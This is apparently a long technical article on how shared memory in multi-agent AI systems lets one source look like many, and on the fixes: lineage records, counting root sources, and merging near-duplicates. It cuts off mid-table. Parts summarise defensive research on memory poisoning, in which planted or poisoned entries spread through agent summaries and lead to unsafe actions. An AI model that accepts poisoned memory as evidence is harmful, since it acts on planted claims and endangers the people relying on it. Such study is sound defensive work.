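# Provenance tracking and deduplication in shared memory for multi-agent AI systems

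## How one source comes to look like many in shared agent memory

Provenance tracking and deduplication help keep a group of AI agents from counting the same evidence several times. In current usage, an AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop in which it receives input, chooses an action such as a web search or a message, receives the result and continues. The model retains nothing between tasks except the text it is given, so developers give agents a memory outside the model. A shared memory is one that several agents write to and retrieve from. An entry is a single stored record, usually a short text. Provenance is the record of where an entry came from and how it was produced, and deduplication means removing or merging entries that repeat one another.

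Agents that share a store also write new entries based on what they or other agents wrote earlier. A single report can become five entries this way within a few days. An agent that judges the evidence by counting agreeing entries will then be too confident, and it may settle on the wrong answer.

### Writing, retrieval and write-back

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey, describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. In the default design, software converts each entry into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. When an agent faces a question, a retriever converts the question into a vector too and returns a fixed number of the nearest entries, perhaps five or ten. The store may hold millions of records, but the reading model, the language model that forms a judgment from the retrieved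 entries, receives only those few.

Systems differ in what they store with the text. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a proposal for shared memory with provenance, each entry includes an identifier, the content, the owning agent, a setting for who may see it, references to its source and any parent entries, an optional trust label and other metadata. The references are important because a retriever that scores only content cannot distinguish two people's separate observations from one agent's rewording of another's note if the wording is similar.

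After reading existing entries in shared memory, an agent may store a new one, such as a summary, a plan or an answer, which every other agent can then read. This is called write-back. It creates a feedback loop because stored entries influence the agents' decisions, which in turn affect what they write next.

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer runs several agents in its purchasing office, and they need to know whether a shipment of parts will arrive by 1 March. A sales representative at the supplier writes that it will, if customs clears it in time.

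1. The agent that handles the mail stores a note of the message, with the condition about customs.
2. A planning agent retrieves the note next morning and stores a daily summary with the line "parts due by 1 March". The condition has gone. Du describes this kind of loss as summarization drift: each round of compression discards some of the rarer details.
3. A third agent draws up the assembly schedule. It retrieves the note and the summary, and it stores the schedule with a remark that parts will be on hand from 1 March.
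4. A fourth agent has the job of checking delivery dates. It finds three entries that agree, and stores the finding that delivery by 1 March is confirmed.
5. At the end of the week the mail agent condenses the recent entries into one more: "supplier delivery on track for 1 March, confirmed by several notes".

Nobody has heard from the supplier since the first message. That message is the root source of all five entries, and the chain of links from each entry back to it is the entry's lineage. Together the five entries form a source family. For the delivery date, entries 2 to 5 are restatements, since they repeat or reword an earlier entry and add no new observation. None of the agents lied or malfunctioned, and each did roughly what its designers would want. But the word "confirmed" is false in any useful sense, and an agent that retrieves entry 4 without its lineage cannot tell this from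 the text.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, measured how much write-back increases one source's share of retrieved memory, though with a single agent. They took 190 questions from public test sets. For each one, they planted in the agent's memory an answer borrowed from a different question in the same set, to stand in for an older claim, and gave the memory one of three histories. In the first, the answer was planted once. In the second, the agent then retrieved from memory six times and wrote nothing. In the third, a new entry derived from the planted answer was added after each of the six retrievals. They then calculated the share of the retrieved list that descended from the planted answer, weighting the entry at rank r by 1/log₂(r+1), so that higher-ranked entries counted more, and scaling each entry by its similarity to the original.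 Across four memory systems, the share was 0.39 to 0.40 after the first history, identical after the second, and 0.93 after the third.

Rereading alone changed nothing, but six rounds of writing let one source fill nearly the whole list. The effect also persisted after the verified answer entered the memory. A model answering from that memory was right on 98% of the questions after either of the first two histories, but on only 64% to 68% after write-back. The planted family still held about two thirds of the weighted list after thirty further retrievals without any writing. The researchers planted the answers and fixed the number of write-backs in advance, so these figures show the effect of six restatements, not how often agents would produce them on their own.

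That frequency is hard to measure even in a running team. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran teams of six agents for six rounds over one store and logged every write and retrieval. Each agent read its assigned sources, retrieved the shared beliefs and then proposed its own claims, so write-back was regularly possible. But the log does not record which stored belief a claim restates, and the agents' declarations of what they had drawn on were incomplete.

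Having several agents adds a further problem, which *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a false majority. Entries by different agents can come from one upstream source, and a system that decides by voting over the retrieved entries counts that source once per entry. The system then stores its conclusion as new evidence, so the majority is larger the next time. Retrieval tends to make this worse, because similarity search favours entries that resemble one another and can leave out the independent entry that would have settled the question.

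### Counting entries and counting sources

Adding two witnesses to the purchasing case makes the effect on a judgment easy to calculate. Source A is the sales representative, whose "yes" now stands in five entries. Source B, a dispatcher at the carrier, says that the parts will not arrive by 1 March. Source C, a clerk at the port, also says no. B and C have not spoken to each other or to A, and the store holds one entry from each. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely before any report, and that each source is right 65% of the time, whichever answer is true, so a single report is informative but weak. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) used the same 65% in its tests of how language models combine reports.

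The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. An even prior is odds of 1. By Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by the probability of hearing that report if the answer is yes, divided by the probability of hearing it if the answer is no. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.857, and a "no" divides them by the same amount, so one report of each kind cancels out. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) likewise observe in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that when two kinds of signals are equally reliable, the updated belief depends only on the difference between their numbers.

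An agent that counts entries has five for yes and two for no. Yes leads by three, so the odds of yes are 1.857³, or about 6.41, and its probability is 6.41/7.41, about 86%. An agent that counts root sources has one for yes and two for no. No leads by one, so the odds of yes are 1/1.857, or about 0.538, and its probability is 0.538/1.538, which is 35%.

| What the agent counts | Yes | No | Odds for yes | Probability of yes |
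|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven entries | 5 | 2 | 6.41 | 86% |
| Root sources | 1 | 2 | 0.538 | 35% |
| The five retrieved entries, if all come from A | 5 | 0 | 22.1 | 96% |

Treating several entries from one root source as independent evidence is double counting, and here it reverses the agent's answer as well as inflating its confidence. In the third row of the table, the retriever returns only five entries, all from A's family, so the objections from B and C never reach the reading model. The effect keeps growing as entries are added to A's family. A sixth would raise the figure for all entries from 86% to 92% without any new information from the supplier, the carrier or the port.

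A language model does not do these multiplications when it reads a list of notes. Shao and colleagues report that, in earlier tests, the amount of overcounting depended on the model and the setting. The two calculations give the extremes against which to judge a model's overcounting.

### What correlated reports are worth

In this deliberately simple example, A's entries add nothing to one another, and B and C are fully independent. Much of what agents store falls between these extremes. If the fourth agent had phoned the sales representative a second time, its entry would have added some information, because the representative might have checked the shipment again. But it would still have repeated anything the representative had misunderstood in the first entry. Dependence is the degree to which two reports tend to be right or wrong together because they share a source of error.

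Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked what a set of dependent sources is worth in independent ones. For the simplest case their answer is a short formula. If k reports have errors with the same variance, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent reports. The derivation takes three steps. When each of k estimates has error variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

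For five reports the formula gives these values:

- With ρ = 0, the five are worth 5 independent reports.
- With ρ = 0.5, they are worth 5/3, or about 1.67.
- With ρ = 1, they are worth exactly 1, as five copies should be.

The middle value is much closer to one than to five, and more reports at that correlation add little. The total never exceeds 1/ρ, no matter how large k gets, so for ρ = 0.5 the limit is two. Clemen and Winkler note that such upper bounds tend to be remarkably low.

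In the shipment example, A's five entries outweigh B and C only if they are worth more than two independent reports, which requires ρ to be below 0.375. This threshold is approximate because the formula assumes normally distributed errors, while the reports here are a plain yes or no. Shao and colleagues computed exact weights for reports of that kind. Someone who counts entries and someone who counts sources are using the same formula with different values of ρ, 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

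Correlations well above zero are common. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a mean of 0.60 between the forecasts of thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, and values of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between forecasts. The correlations between errors may be smaller, because competent forecasters agree partly by following the same facts. For language models, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models acting as judges, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

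The judges' result also suggests that lineage can't reveal every cause of correlated entries. Lin and colleagues list shared bias as a cause, along with a shared upstream source. Two agents built on the same model could misread two unrelated documents in the same way, and their entries would then contain the same error despite having separate root sources.

### Precedents in economics and psychology

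Economists and psychologists had already described the same mistake in people. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who fail to account for repetition in the information they receive, a failure it calls persuasion bias. In the model, a person's influence on the group's opinion depends on how well connected that person is, as well as on accuracy. Similarly, agents using a shared store could retrieve and restate one agent's entries more than others, whatever their quality, because that agent writes often or its phrasing resembles the questions they ask.

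Correlation neglect is a broader term for treating correlated signals as independent when forming beliefs. The standard reference is Enke and Zimmermann (2019), whose experiments *Sequential Naive Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank, 2021) cites as part of the evidence that people who learn from one another do not update by Bayes' rule. The political model in *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg, 2019) has a structure similar to the purchasing office. Every voter receives a private signal and the report of the same biased newspaper, and voters then share what they know on social media without accounting for the correlation. A voter can therefore count the newspaper's report once after reading it and again each time an acquaintance passes on what they know.

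The third precedent is an experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) on what they called the illusion of consensus. Participants read news articles supporting a claim, such as that a new tax policy would boost economic growth. In one condition each article cited a different expert, and in the other all the articles cited the same expert. Confidence in the claim rose above the baseline in both conditions, and participants did not distinguish between the two kinds of agreement. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) suspected that this was partly because the original study used only four repetitions. They showed people up to ten social media posts about genetically modified crops. Over the first few posts, confidence rose about equally in both conditions. After that, it levelled off among people who kept seeing one expert but continued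 to rise among those who saw new experts.

People can therefore discount a repeated source, at least when every post names the expert and the repetition goes on long enough to be obvious. Entries in a shared store often meet neither condition. The later notes about the shipment do not mention the sales representative, and five of them were enough to raise 35% to 86%.

### Three remedies

Designers of shared memory have three main ways to keep one source from looking like many. They can record the provenance of each entry, trace it back to a root source, and give each root source the weight of one report, however many entries descend from it. They can merge near-duplicate entries into one. Or they can show the reading model the source of each entry and let the model decide how much weight to give it.

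## The case for recording lineage and counting original sources

Supporters of lineage records argue that software can keep track of an entry's origin even when its wording changes. An agent can shorten, translate or combine the entries it reads, and after a few rounds the text may contain no trace of the original. But software can log which entries the agent read, what it stored and when, and later rewording does not alter that log.

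Zep (2026), a company that sells memory software for agents, gives a medical example. An agent retrieves the sentence "Patient has a penicillin allergy", which a language model composed from a hospital record, a lab report and a remark the patient typed into an intake chat. Because the sentence doesn't match any of the three word for word, a program can't find its sources later by comparing text. Zep's software therefore stores links to the sources when it creates the fact. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also argue that accountability begins when an agent writes an entry. Without a record from that moment, a later check can examine only the entry's surface content.

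With the links in place, an agent can tell whether two similar entries are copies by following each one back to its root source. It then applies the count-once rule, treating all entries from the same root source as one report. In the shipment example, this changes the result from 86% to 35%.

### The lineage record and its graph

For each write to memory, Wang and colleagues recommend storing the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced the text, a confidence value and the history of updates. Counting sources requires only five fields: the root source, the parents (the items from which the writer directly made the entry), the writer, the time and the kind of derivation. For the sales representative's family, the records might look like this:

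| Entry | Parents | Writer | Time | Kind of derivation | Root source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Note of the message | Sales representative's message | Mail agent | Monday | Report | Sales representative's message |
| 2. Daily summary | 1 | Planning agent | Tuesday | Summary | Same message |
| 3. Assembly schedule | 1, 2 | Scheduling agent | Wednesday | Plan | Same message |
| 4. "Delivery confirmed" | 1, 2, 3 | Checking agent | Thursday | Inference | Same message |
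| 5. Weekly digest | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Mail agent | Friday | Summary | Same message |

The last column follows from the parents. When an agent stores an entry, the software combines the root sources of all its parents into one set. An entry can therefore have several root sources, although each entry here has only one.

The record can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each source and entry and an arrow from each parent to each entry made from it. Root sources have no incoming arrows. The arrows can't form a loop if agents only add entries and never change old ones, because a parent always exists before the entries made from it. If the mail agent overwrote entry 1 with text from entry 5, which was itself derived from entry 1, entry 1 would become its own ancestor.

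The kind of derivation matters because it distinguishes an observation from a conclusion about stored notes. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) gives each item an explicit role, such as observed event, attributed report, memory interpretation or hypothesis. Its rules bar an agent from turning a guess or unverified web text into an observation by writing it down again. In the table, the word "inference" beside entry 4 would show a reader that the checking agent had contacted nobody.

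This kind of graph predates AI agents. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops technical standards for the web, issued PROV-DM, a general model for recording provenance. As Wang and colleagues describe it, PROV-DM distinguishes entities, such as documents, from activities, such as writing a summary, and from the agents responsible. In the shipment example, the planning agent's activity used entry 1 and generated entry 2, and entry 2 is also linked to entry 1 as derived from it. The survey keeps these three relations for AI agents and adds two that PROV-DM lacks, support and contradiction. PROV-DM records how an item was produced, while support and contradiction depend on the content of both the source and the claim.

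Zep gives three reasons why a single source field, though simpler, fails: a fact may draw on several sources, two records may turn out to describe the same person, and new information may replace an old fact. Zep's software therefore attaches a set of sources to each fact, and when it merges "J. Smith" with "John Smith" it keeps the sources of both. The set also includes any source that later invalidated the fact, so a program that counted every link as support would count some objections as confirmations. Lineage used for counting has to identify each source and record whether it supports or invalidates the fact.

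The same links help when a source turns out to be wrong. If the sales representative withdraws the message, the software can find all five entries, including those that don't mention the supplier. Similarly, Zep removes a fact only when no remaining source supports it. If the intake chat were deleted, the penicillin allergy would stay in memory because the hospital record and the lab report still support it. This is Zep's description of its own product, and it includes no measurements of how accurate the links are.

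Few memory systems keep records of this quality. All the memory systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed had some support for tracing writes and retrievals, but none fully supported checking an entry against its evidence. The only systems in their comparison that did were security systems that monitor memory from outside, and these do not retain the information they gather about an entry beyond the session.

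### A test for independence

When every entry has one root source, counting root sources is straightforward. It becomes harder when an entry combines several. He and Yu give a precise rule for such cases, as part of a proposal to control what an agent may claim about itself and its user. Let R(u) be the set of accepted root sources among the ancestors of entry u. Two entries u and v are independent only if

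R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅.

Each entry must have at least one accepted root source, and the two entries must have none in common. A root source is accepted if it meets the system's own policy. For a message from a person, for instance, He and Yu require a check of who sent it and through which channel. If entries without an accepted root source were allowed, two guesses that agents made up would pass as independent confirmations, because they would have no sources in common.

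Suppose the purchasing office also wants to know whether the shipment has left the factory, and three entries record that it has. The first combines messages from the sales representative (A) and the carrier's dispatcher (B). The second combines the dispatcher's message with one from the port clerk (C). The third comes from a customs broker (D).

| Pair of entries | Root sources | Shared | Independent? |
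|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | {A, B} and {B, C} | B | No |
| First and third | {A, B} and {D} | None | Yes |
| Second and third | {B, C} and {D} | None | Yes |

The entries have four root sources, but at most two entries are independent of each other, either the first and third or the second and third. If each source is right 65% of the time, as in the earlier calculations, two agreeing reports make a claim about 78% likely to be true, and four make it about 92% likely.

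The correct count depends on what the agent can read. If it opens the four original messages and finds that each confirms the departure, it may count four. If it has only the three entries, it doesn't know which messages contained the information. The correct count would be two if, for example, only the dispatcher and the broker mentioned the departure and the first two entries both repeated the dispatcher.

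If each entry took the claim from at least one of its own root sources, the number of mutually independent entries can't exceed the number of root sources that actually support the claim, because no two independent entries share a root source. Counting independent entries therefore gives a safe minimum for the number of supporting sources, and He and Yu call their definition conservative. Finding the largest independent group is computationally hard for large collections, but for ten retrieved entries a program can check all 1,024 combinations.

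The guarantee also depends on where the recorded lineage stops. If two websites repeat the same press release but the system records only the web pages, the two entries will appear to have separate root sources. Zep treats a chat message or a chunk of a document as a raw source, so two chunks of one report would count as two root sources unless the system also linked them to the report. An agent's chat message that repeats a stored fact could also become a new root source if the software took it in as raw material. Therefore, although a shared root source shows that two entries are connected, they may be connected even when no shared source is recorded.

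He and Yu checked their design on 24 hand-written cases. The proposed statement was unsafe to release without qualification in 19 of them and properly supported in the other five. Three of the unsafe cases concerned shared origin: a claim that traced back to a single chat session, a chain of three derivations from one session, and a set of entries whose root sources overlapped so much that they left fewer than the two independent sources the policy required. The other unsafe cases included expired permissions, private records and conflicting claims.

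| Release rule | Unsafe statements released | Supported statements released |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything stored or generated | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check a source label on each entry | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check roles, root sources, dates and access | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

The source label stopped only one unsafe statement, so it must have let through at least two of the three cases of shared origin. Even when each entry's label is accurate, the labels may not show that the entries share an origin.

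The perfect score in the last row is much weaker evidence than it looks. He and Yu wrote both the rules and the cases, and the software received a list of each item's root sources, so it never had to trace a graph. The cases also involved no language model or retriever. They confirm that the program follows its specification, as He and Yu acknowledge, but not that agents would produce correct lineage or reason better with it.

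### Scoring an entry through its ancestors

*MAP-Graph* tests lineage in a running workflow, though for a different purpose. It mainly addresses the risk that a harmless-looking summary may derive from a poisoned, private or withdrawn source. For example, if one agent stores a note from a poisoned document and another summarises the note, the summary may read normally, but its lineage still leads to the document.

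When an agent makes a query, the system first removes entries that the agent may not read. It then multiplies each remaining entry's similarity to the query by a path-trust value between 0 and 1, and it returns the five entries with the highest scores. Path trust is the product of six factors:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Source trust | Lowest trust label among the source ancestors, or 0.80 if no source is on record |
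| Path integrity | 1, multiplied by 0.25 if any ancestor is untrusted or poisoned, by 0.45 if any is private and by 0.15 if any is revoked |
| Transformation | 1 minus 0.10 for a summary, 0.08 for an agent's message and 0.03 for each transformation in its history, with a minimum of 0.35 |
| Permission | 1 if the agent may read the entry, otherwise 0 |
| Verification | 1 plus 0.05 for each high-trust ancestor, with a maximum of 1.20 |
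| Writer reliability | 0.95 by default |

For example, a summary might have two transformations in its history, a source trust of 0.80, no high-trust ancestors and nothing suspicious in its past. Its transformation factor is 1 − 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.84, and its path trust is 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.95, or about 0.64. If the original source turns out to be poisoned, the integrity factor drops to 0.25 and path trust drops to about 0.16, even though the summary's wording is unchanged.

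The system rechecks the supporting entries before the agent acts. The best-supported path must reach 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. The rules also block a high-risk action if any supporting entry has a poisoned, private or revoked ancestor. The summary in the example could therefore support an answer or an ordinary action before the discovery, but neither afterwards.

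The researchers ran 2,700 synthetic tasks in office work, software engineering and research assistance. In each task, four agents each took one turn, and then the system allowed or restricted a proposed action. The most informative comparison is with a control that had the same kinds of labels on each entry, such as owner, trust and access rights, but never followed links to earlier ancestors.

| Measure | Labels on each entry only | *MAP-Graph* |
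|---|---|---|
| Task success | 74.67% | 94.96% |
| Exactly correct decision | 46.41% | 72.70% |
| Unsafe actions, all tasks | 20.81% | 1.52% |
| Harmful actions in tasks with poisoned sources | 36.44% | 0% |

Task success is the more lenient measure because it accepts any safe restriction, even when the correct decision was a specific one. The control's result on poisoned sources still supports the central argument for lineage, which is that an entry's own labels can fail to show a problem several steps back.

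Removing the path-trust calculation raised unsafe actions from 1.52% to 8.56%. Without the check before action they rose to 27.00%, and without the rules for affected ancestors to 25.41%. The recorded ancestry thus reduced unsafe actions more through firm rules about what an agent may do than through the graded trust score.

Several features of the test limit how far these results extend. The tasks came with trust and access labels, so the system didn't have to discover which source was poisoned. The researchers ran each method once, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and cleared the memory between tasks. In a smaller test with another model, GLM-4-9B, the control had higher task success than *MAP-Graph* (88.89% against 86.30%), although *MAP-Graph* still allowed fewer unsafe actions.

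The results are only indirect evidence about double counting, because *MAP-Graph* scores each entry separately. It doesn't merge entries with the same meaning or check whether the retrieved entries share a root source. The five entries about the sales representative's message could all score respectably and fill all five places. The verification factor even raises an entry's score for each high-trust ancestor, whether or not those ancestors are independent. The graph does contain the links that the disjoint-roots test requires, so a designer could add a counting step or return one entry per source family. Li, Yao and colleagues examine the second rule in *Memory Echo*.

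### Who records the parents

Every method so far relies on the list of parents, which is harder to obtain than the writer's name or the time. Software can log a model's context, the text it received before writing, but can't determine which parts of that text shaped the result. Wang and colleagues note that a step may consume ten items and depend on only one.

The survey classifies links by how they are created. Software that runs an agent can log which items the agent used. The agent can also declare its own sources, for example by citing them, or a person or program can infer dependence afterwards. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest kind, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on an entry it never mentions.

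*MAP-Graph* takes the first approach, recording every entry the writer retrieved and every source visible at that step as parents of the new entry. This is sensible for security, since any poisoned item in the context might have influenced the text, and an unnecessary warning usually does less harm than a missed attack. When counting evidence, however, an unnecessary parent can cause an independent source to be left out of the count.

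Suppose an agent phones the port clerk, who says that the parts will not arrive by 1 March, and the dispatcher's note happens to be in the agent's context when it records the call. The log links the new entry to both the clerk and the dispatcher, so the entry shares a root source with the dispatcher's own entry, and the two objections count as one. If the writers of both notes had also retrieved the sales representative's message, no two of the seven entries would pass the test for independence. A summary that every agent retrieves before writing would have the same effect across the whole store.

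Asking the writer to cite its sources produces the opposite error. Li, Wang and colleagues found that agents' source declarations were incomplete in their six-agent teams. For example, the checking agent might write "delivery confirmed" after reading the earlier notes and the customs broker's message that the shipment had left the factory. If it cites only the broker, its entry appears independent of the sales representative's message, even though it took the delivery date from that message.

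With sources that are right 65% of the time, these errors change the count as follows:

| Recorded parents | Independent yes | Independent no | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for every entry | 1 | 2 | 35% |
| Port clerk's note also linked to the dispatcher | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| "Delivery confirmed" linked only to the broker | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Entries 2 to 5 without parents and treated as root sources | 5 | 2 | 86% |

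The last row shows that a lineage system with missing links can be as wrong as one that counts every entry. He and Yu's requirement that each entry have an accepted root source prevents this failure, because an entry without one can't count as independent. The requirement doesn't help in the third row, where the entry has an acceptable root source but leaves out another.

Inference could correct some of these errors. A program can remove one item from the writer's context, run the step again and see whether the new entry changes. According to Wang and colleagues, this takes one extra run for each possible link. But the test can miss a dependence when several entries restate the same information. If the program removes only entry 1, the checking agent can still find the delivery date in entries 2 and 3, so the result stays the same and entry 1 looks irrelevant. The same is true of entries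 2 and 3. To detect the dependence, the program would have to remove the whole source family at once.

An option that takes less work is to keep the logged and declared parents as separate lists and count independent entries with each. If the log includes everything the writer read, it can only add shared root sources, so it gives the lowest count. The declared list gives the highest, provided that its citations are genuine and each entry traces back to an accepted root source. In the shipment example, with both recording errors present, each side has one or two independent reports. The probability of delivery by 1 March then lies between 35%, with one yes and two no, and 65%, with two yes and one no. An agent that sees this range has good reason to contact the supplier again before it stores "confirmed".

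## The case for merging near-duplicate entries

Merging requires no record of how an entry was produced. A program compares the texts in the store, finds entries with nearly the same meaning and replaces them with one. It can therefore clean up a store that agents have filled for a year without recording lineage, and nobody has to work out which items in the writing agent's context each entry was derived from.

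Merging also frees places in the short list that the reading model receives. In the shipment example, the sales representative's family can fill all five places. When that family is merged into one entry, the objections from the dispatcher and the port clerk move into the list, and the probability of delivery by 1 March drops from 96% to 35%, the same result as counting root sources. *MemX* (Sun, 2026) describes this crowding in a test store for a personal assistant, where the first five results for questions about procedures were all variants of one topic when duplicates weren't filtered.

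In *MEMREFINE*, Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that merging can remove repetition without removing much information. They built memory stores from LoCoMo, a public set of ten long conversations with 1,986 questions, then deleted or merged similar entries until the stores were 70% of their original size. They scored the answers with F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how well an answer's words match those of a reference answer. The score was 0.4013 before the reduction and 0.4014 after. When they kept a random selection of entries with about the same total size, it fell to 0.3085.

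### From a new entry to a decision

Most designs use some version of these five steps:

1. The software converts the new entry into a vector, as it does for retrieval.
2. It fetches the stored entries with the nearest vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
3. It drops every neighbour whose similarity is below a threshold.
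4. A fixed rule or a language model decides whether the remaining entries duplicate the new one.
5. The software writes the new entry, updates an old one or skips the write.

The threshold determines how often the fourth step happens. In *PlugMem* (2026), raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 reduced the number of entries that triggered a merge from 477 to 171, out of 3,413. A good threshold for one embedding model (the model that produces the vectors) may be wrong for another. *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) notes that with its embedding model, even unrelated short descriptions do not score near zero.

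Their own design doesn't use a language model in the fourth step. It stores people, places, events and other items as nodes in a graph. If a new item has the same type and title as a stored one, the software treats them as the same item. Otherwise, it finds the nearest stored item and counts it as a match if the similarity is above 0.92.

A match also raises the stored item's access count, which feeds into the score that decides what the system later forgets. The system is therefore less likely to forget an item that agents mention five times than one they mention once, even though it stores only one copy of each. *Entity-Collision* (2026) uses the same threshold, but skipping a duplicate never changes the confidence value of the entry that stays. This prevents restatements from raising confidence, but it also prevents a second, independent source from doing so.

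### What counts as the same

The designs differ most in the fourth step, and in particular in what two entries must share before the software treats one as superfluous.

| Design | What the entries must share | Possible decisions | What happens to the duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Content | Create, update, no-op | The software never stores it |
| MemRefine | Facts | Delete, merge, preserve | The software deletes it or rewrites both entries as one |
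| SLICE-Mem | Fact or event | Ignore, dedup, supersede, qualify | It stays in the store but drops out of searches |
| *Selective Forgetting* | Title, or similarity above 0.92 | Match or new item | The software maps it to the existing item |
| MemX | Text, or type and tags | Show or omit | It stays in the store but drops out of that search |

*AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the five built for many agents and many users. It skips the neighbour search and the threshold, and gives a language model the new entry together with every stored entry it could duplicate. The model chooses "create" if nothing equivalent exists, "update" if an entry on the same topic is out of date, and "no-op" if the store already contains the information. To protect privacy, the software compares public entries only with public ones, and private entries only with the same user's private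 ones. A private note and a public summary of the same message are therefore never compared, so both remain.

The no-op decision makes evidence harder to weigh. If the dispatcher's objection is already in the store when the port clerk reports the same thing, "no-op" is the correct choice under AIM's rules, and the store has no record that a second source agreed.

MemRefine, Kim and colleagues' proposed system, works on a finished store. It takes the most similar pair of entries that it hasn't yet examined and gives both texts to a language model, which can delete one, merge them or keep both. The process repeats until the store fits its size limit or no pairs are left. Under its prompt, the model should lean towards deletion when two entries differ only in wording. If the dispatcher's and the clerk's notes both read "parts will not arrive by 1 March", the model should delete one, even though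 this discards an independent report of the delay. The notes might survive as a merged entry if they named the two people, because the prompt lists names among the facts to preserve.

*SLICE-Mem* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest test for merging. It records a single user's conversations, in which two separate purchases or meetings can produce identical sentences. The software accepts a language model's decision that two entries describe the same event only if the model quotes a supporting passage from the later entry and the entries share either recorded provenance or an explicit event date. Otherwise, both entries stay active.

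This is the only one of the five rules that can take an entry's origin into account, and with the provenance option it comes close to merging within a source family. The date option is less suitable for a shared store. The dispatcher and the clerk both wrote about the same delivery and date, so their notes could be mistaken for one account recorded twice. That inference is reasonable for a single user's diary, where the same person usually wrote both entries, but in the purchasing office it would hide the fact that there was a second witness.

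### What the tests measured

The five studies measured answer quality, storage, retrieval or the choice of operation, and only some of the results isolate the effect of merging. None tested whether a model reading the memory weighs evidence better after entries are merged.

Kim and colleagues come closest, because they also replaced the language model's decision with a fixed rule. The rule deletes one entry of a pair if their similarity is above a threshold and merges the two if it is below. These are the F1 scores on LoCoMo:

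| Storage kept | Language model decides | Fixed similarity rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4014 | 0.4015 |
| 60% | 0.3977 | 0.3952 |
| 50% | 0.3902 | 0.3989 |
| 40% | 0.3844 | 0.3795 |
| 30% | 0.3628 | 0.3482 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that similarity is good enough for proposing pairs but too weak a basis for deciding what happens to them. Their figures support this only for the smallest stores. The rule did better at 50%, and each figure comes from a single run, so differences of less than 0.01 may be noise. At 70%, the average held steady because gains on other question types offset a drop in F1 from 0.3310 to 0.2938 on the questions they label counterfactual.

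Chen and colleagues tested SLICE-Mem's store before and after an offline pass that looked for duplicates and outdated entries. On Memora, a test that penalises answers based on information the system should have forgotten, the score rose from 46.60 to 46.74 or 47.29, depending on which model made the decisions. On LongMemEval-S, a test of memory across long chat histories, accuracy fell from 56.8% to 56.0% with either model. These changes are small, and the scores come from separate runs with no estimate of random variation. The comparison also can't separate the effect of removing duplicates from that of hiding outdated entries.

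The evidence on the other two storage designs is even weaker. Johnson and colleagues replayed 672 simulated interactions from 93 users and checked whether AIM chose the expected operations. With the best model, it did so in 58.8% of cases, or 70.5% when the scoring allowed for the effects of earlier mistakes. These figures include operations such as reading and deleting, and Johnson and colleagues give no separate figure for duplicates. On LoCoMo's single-fact questions, AIM scored 0.280, compared with 0.671 for Mem0, a common memory system. They suggest that excessive consolidation was one cause of the low score, but they did not test AIM without that stage. Rusu and colleagues tested graph storage and forgetting but report no result for their duplicate check.

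### Missed duplicates and false merges

A merging program can miss a duplicate, leaving a restatement in place, or make a false merge, combining entries it should have kept apart. Raising the threshold for merging reduces false merges but increases missed duplicates.

Rusu and colleagues chose 0.92 by running prompts that referred to the same items in different words and looking for the best compromise between false merges and missed duplicates. They preferred a high value because a false merge in their graph is irreversible and corrupts every link attached to either item, while a missed duplicate leaves a redundant item that a later pass can still catch. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging knowledge from separate agent memories, also treats the false merge as the dangerous error.

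That reasoning works better for saving storage than for weighing evidence. A missed duplicate takes up little space, but it lets one source count twice, which merging is supposed to prevent. The shipment example, with invented similarity values, shows how the errors interact. The later entries in the sales representative's family have these similarities to the first note: 0.94 for the daily summary, 0.90 for the weekly digest, 0.86 for "delivery confirmed" and 0.78 for the assembly schedule. The two objections have a similarity of 0.91 to each other. The program never merges entries that contradict each other.

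| Threshold | Entries the program merges | Yes | No | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | None | 5 | 2 | 86% |
| 0.92 | Note and summary | 4 | 2 | 78% |
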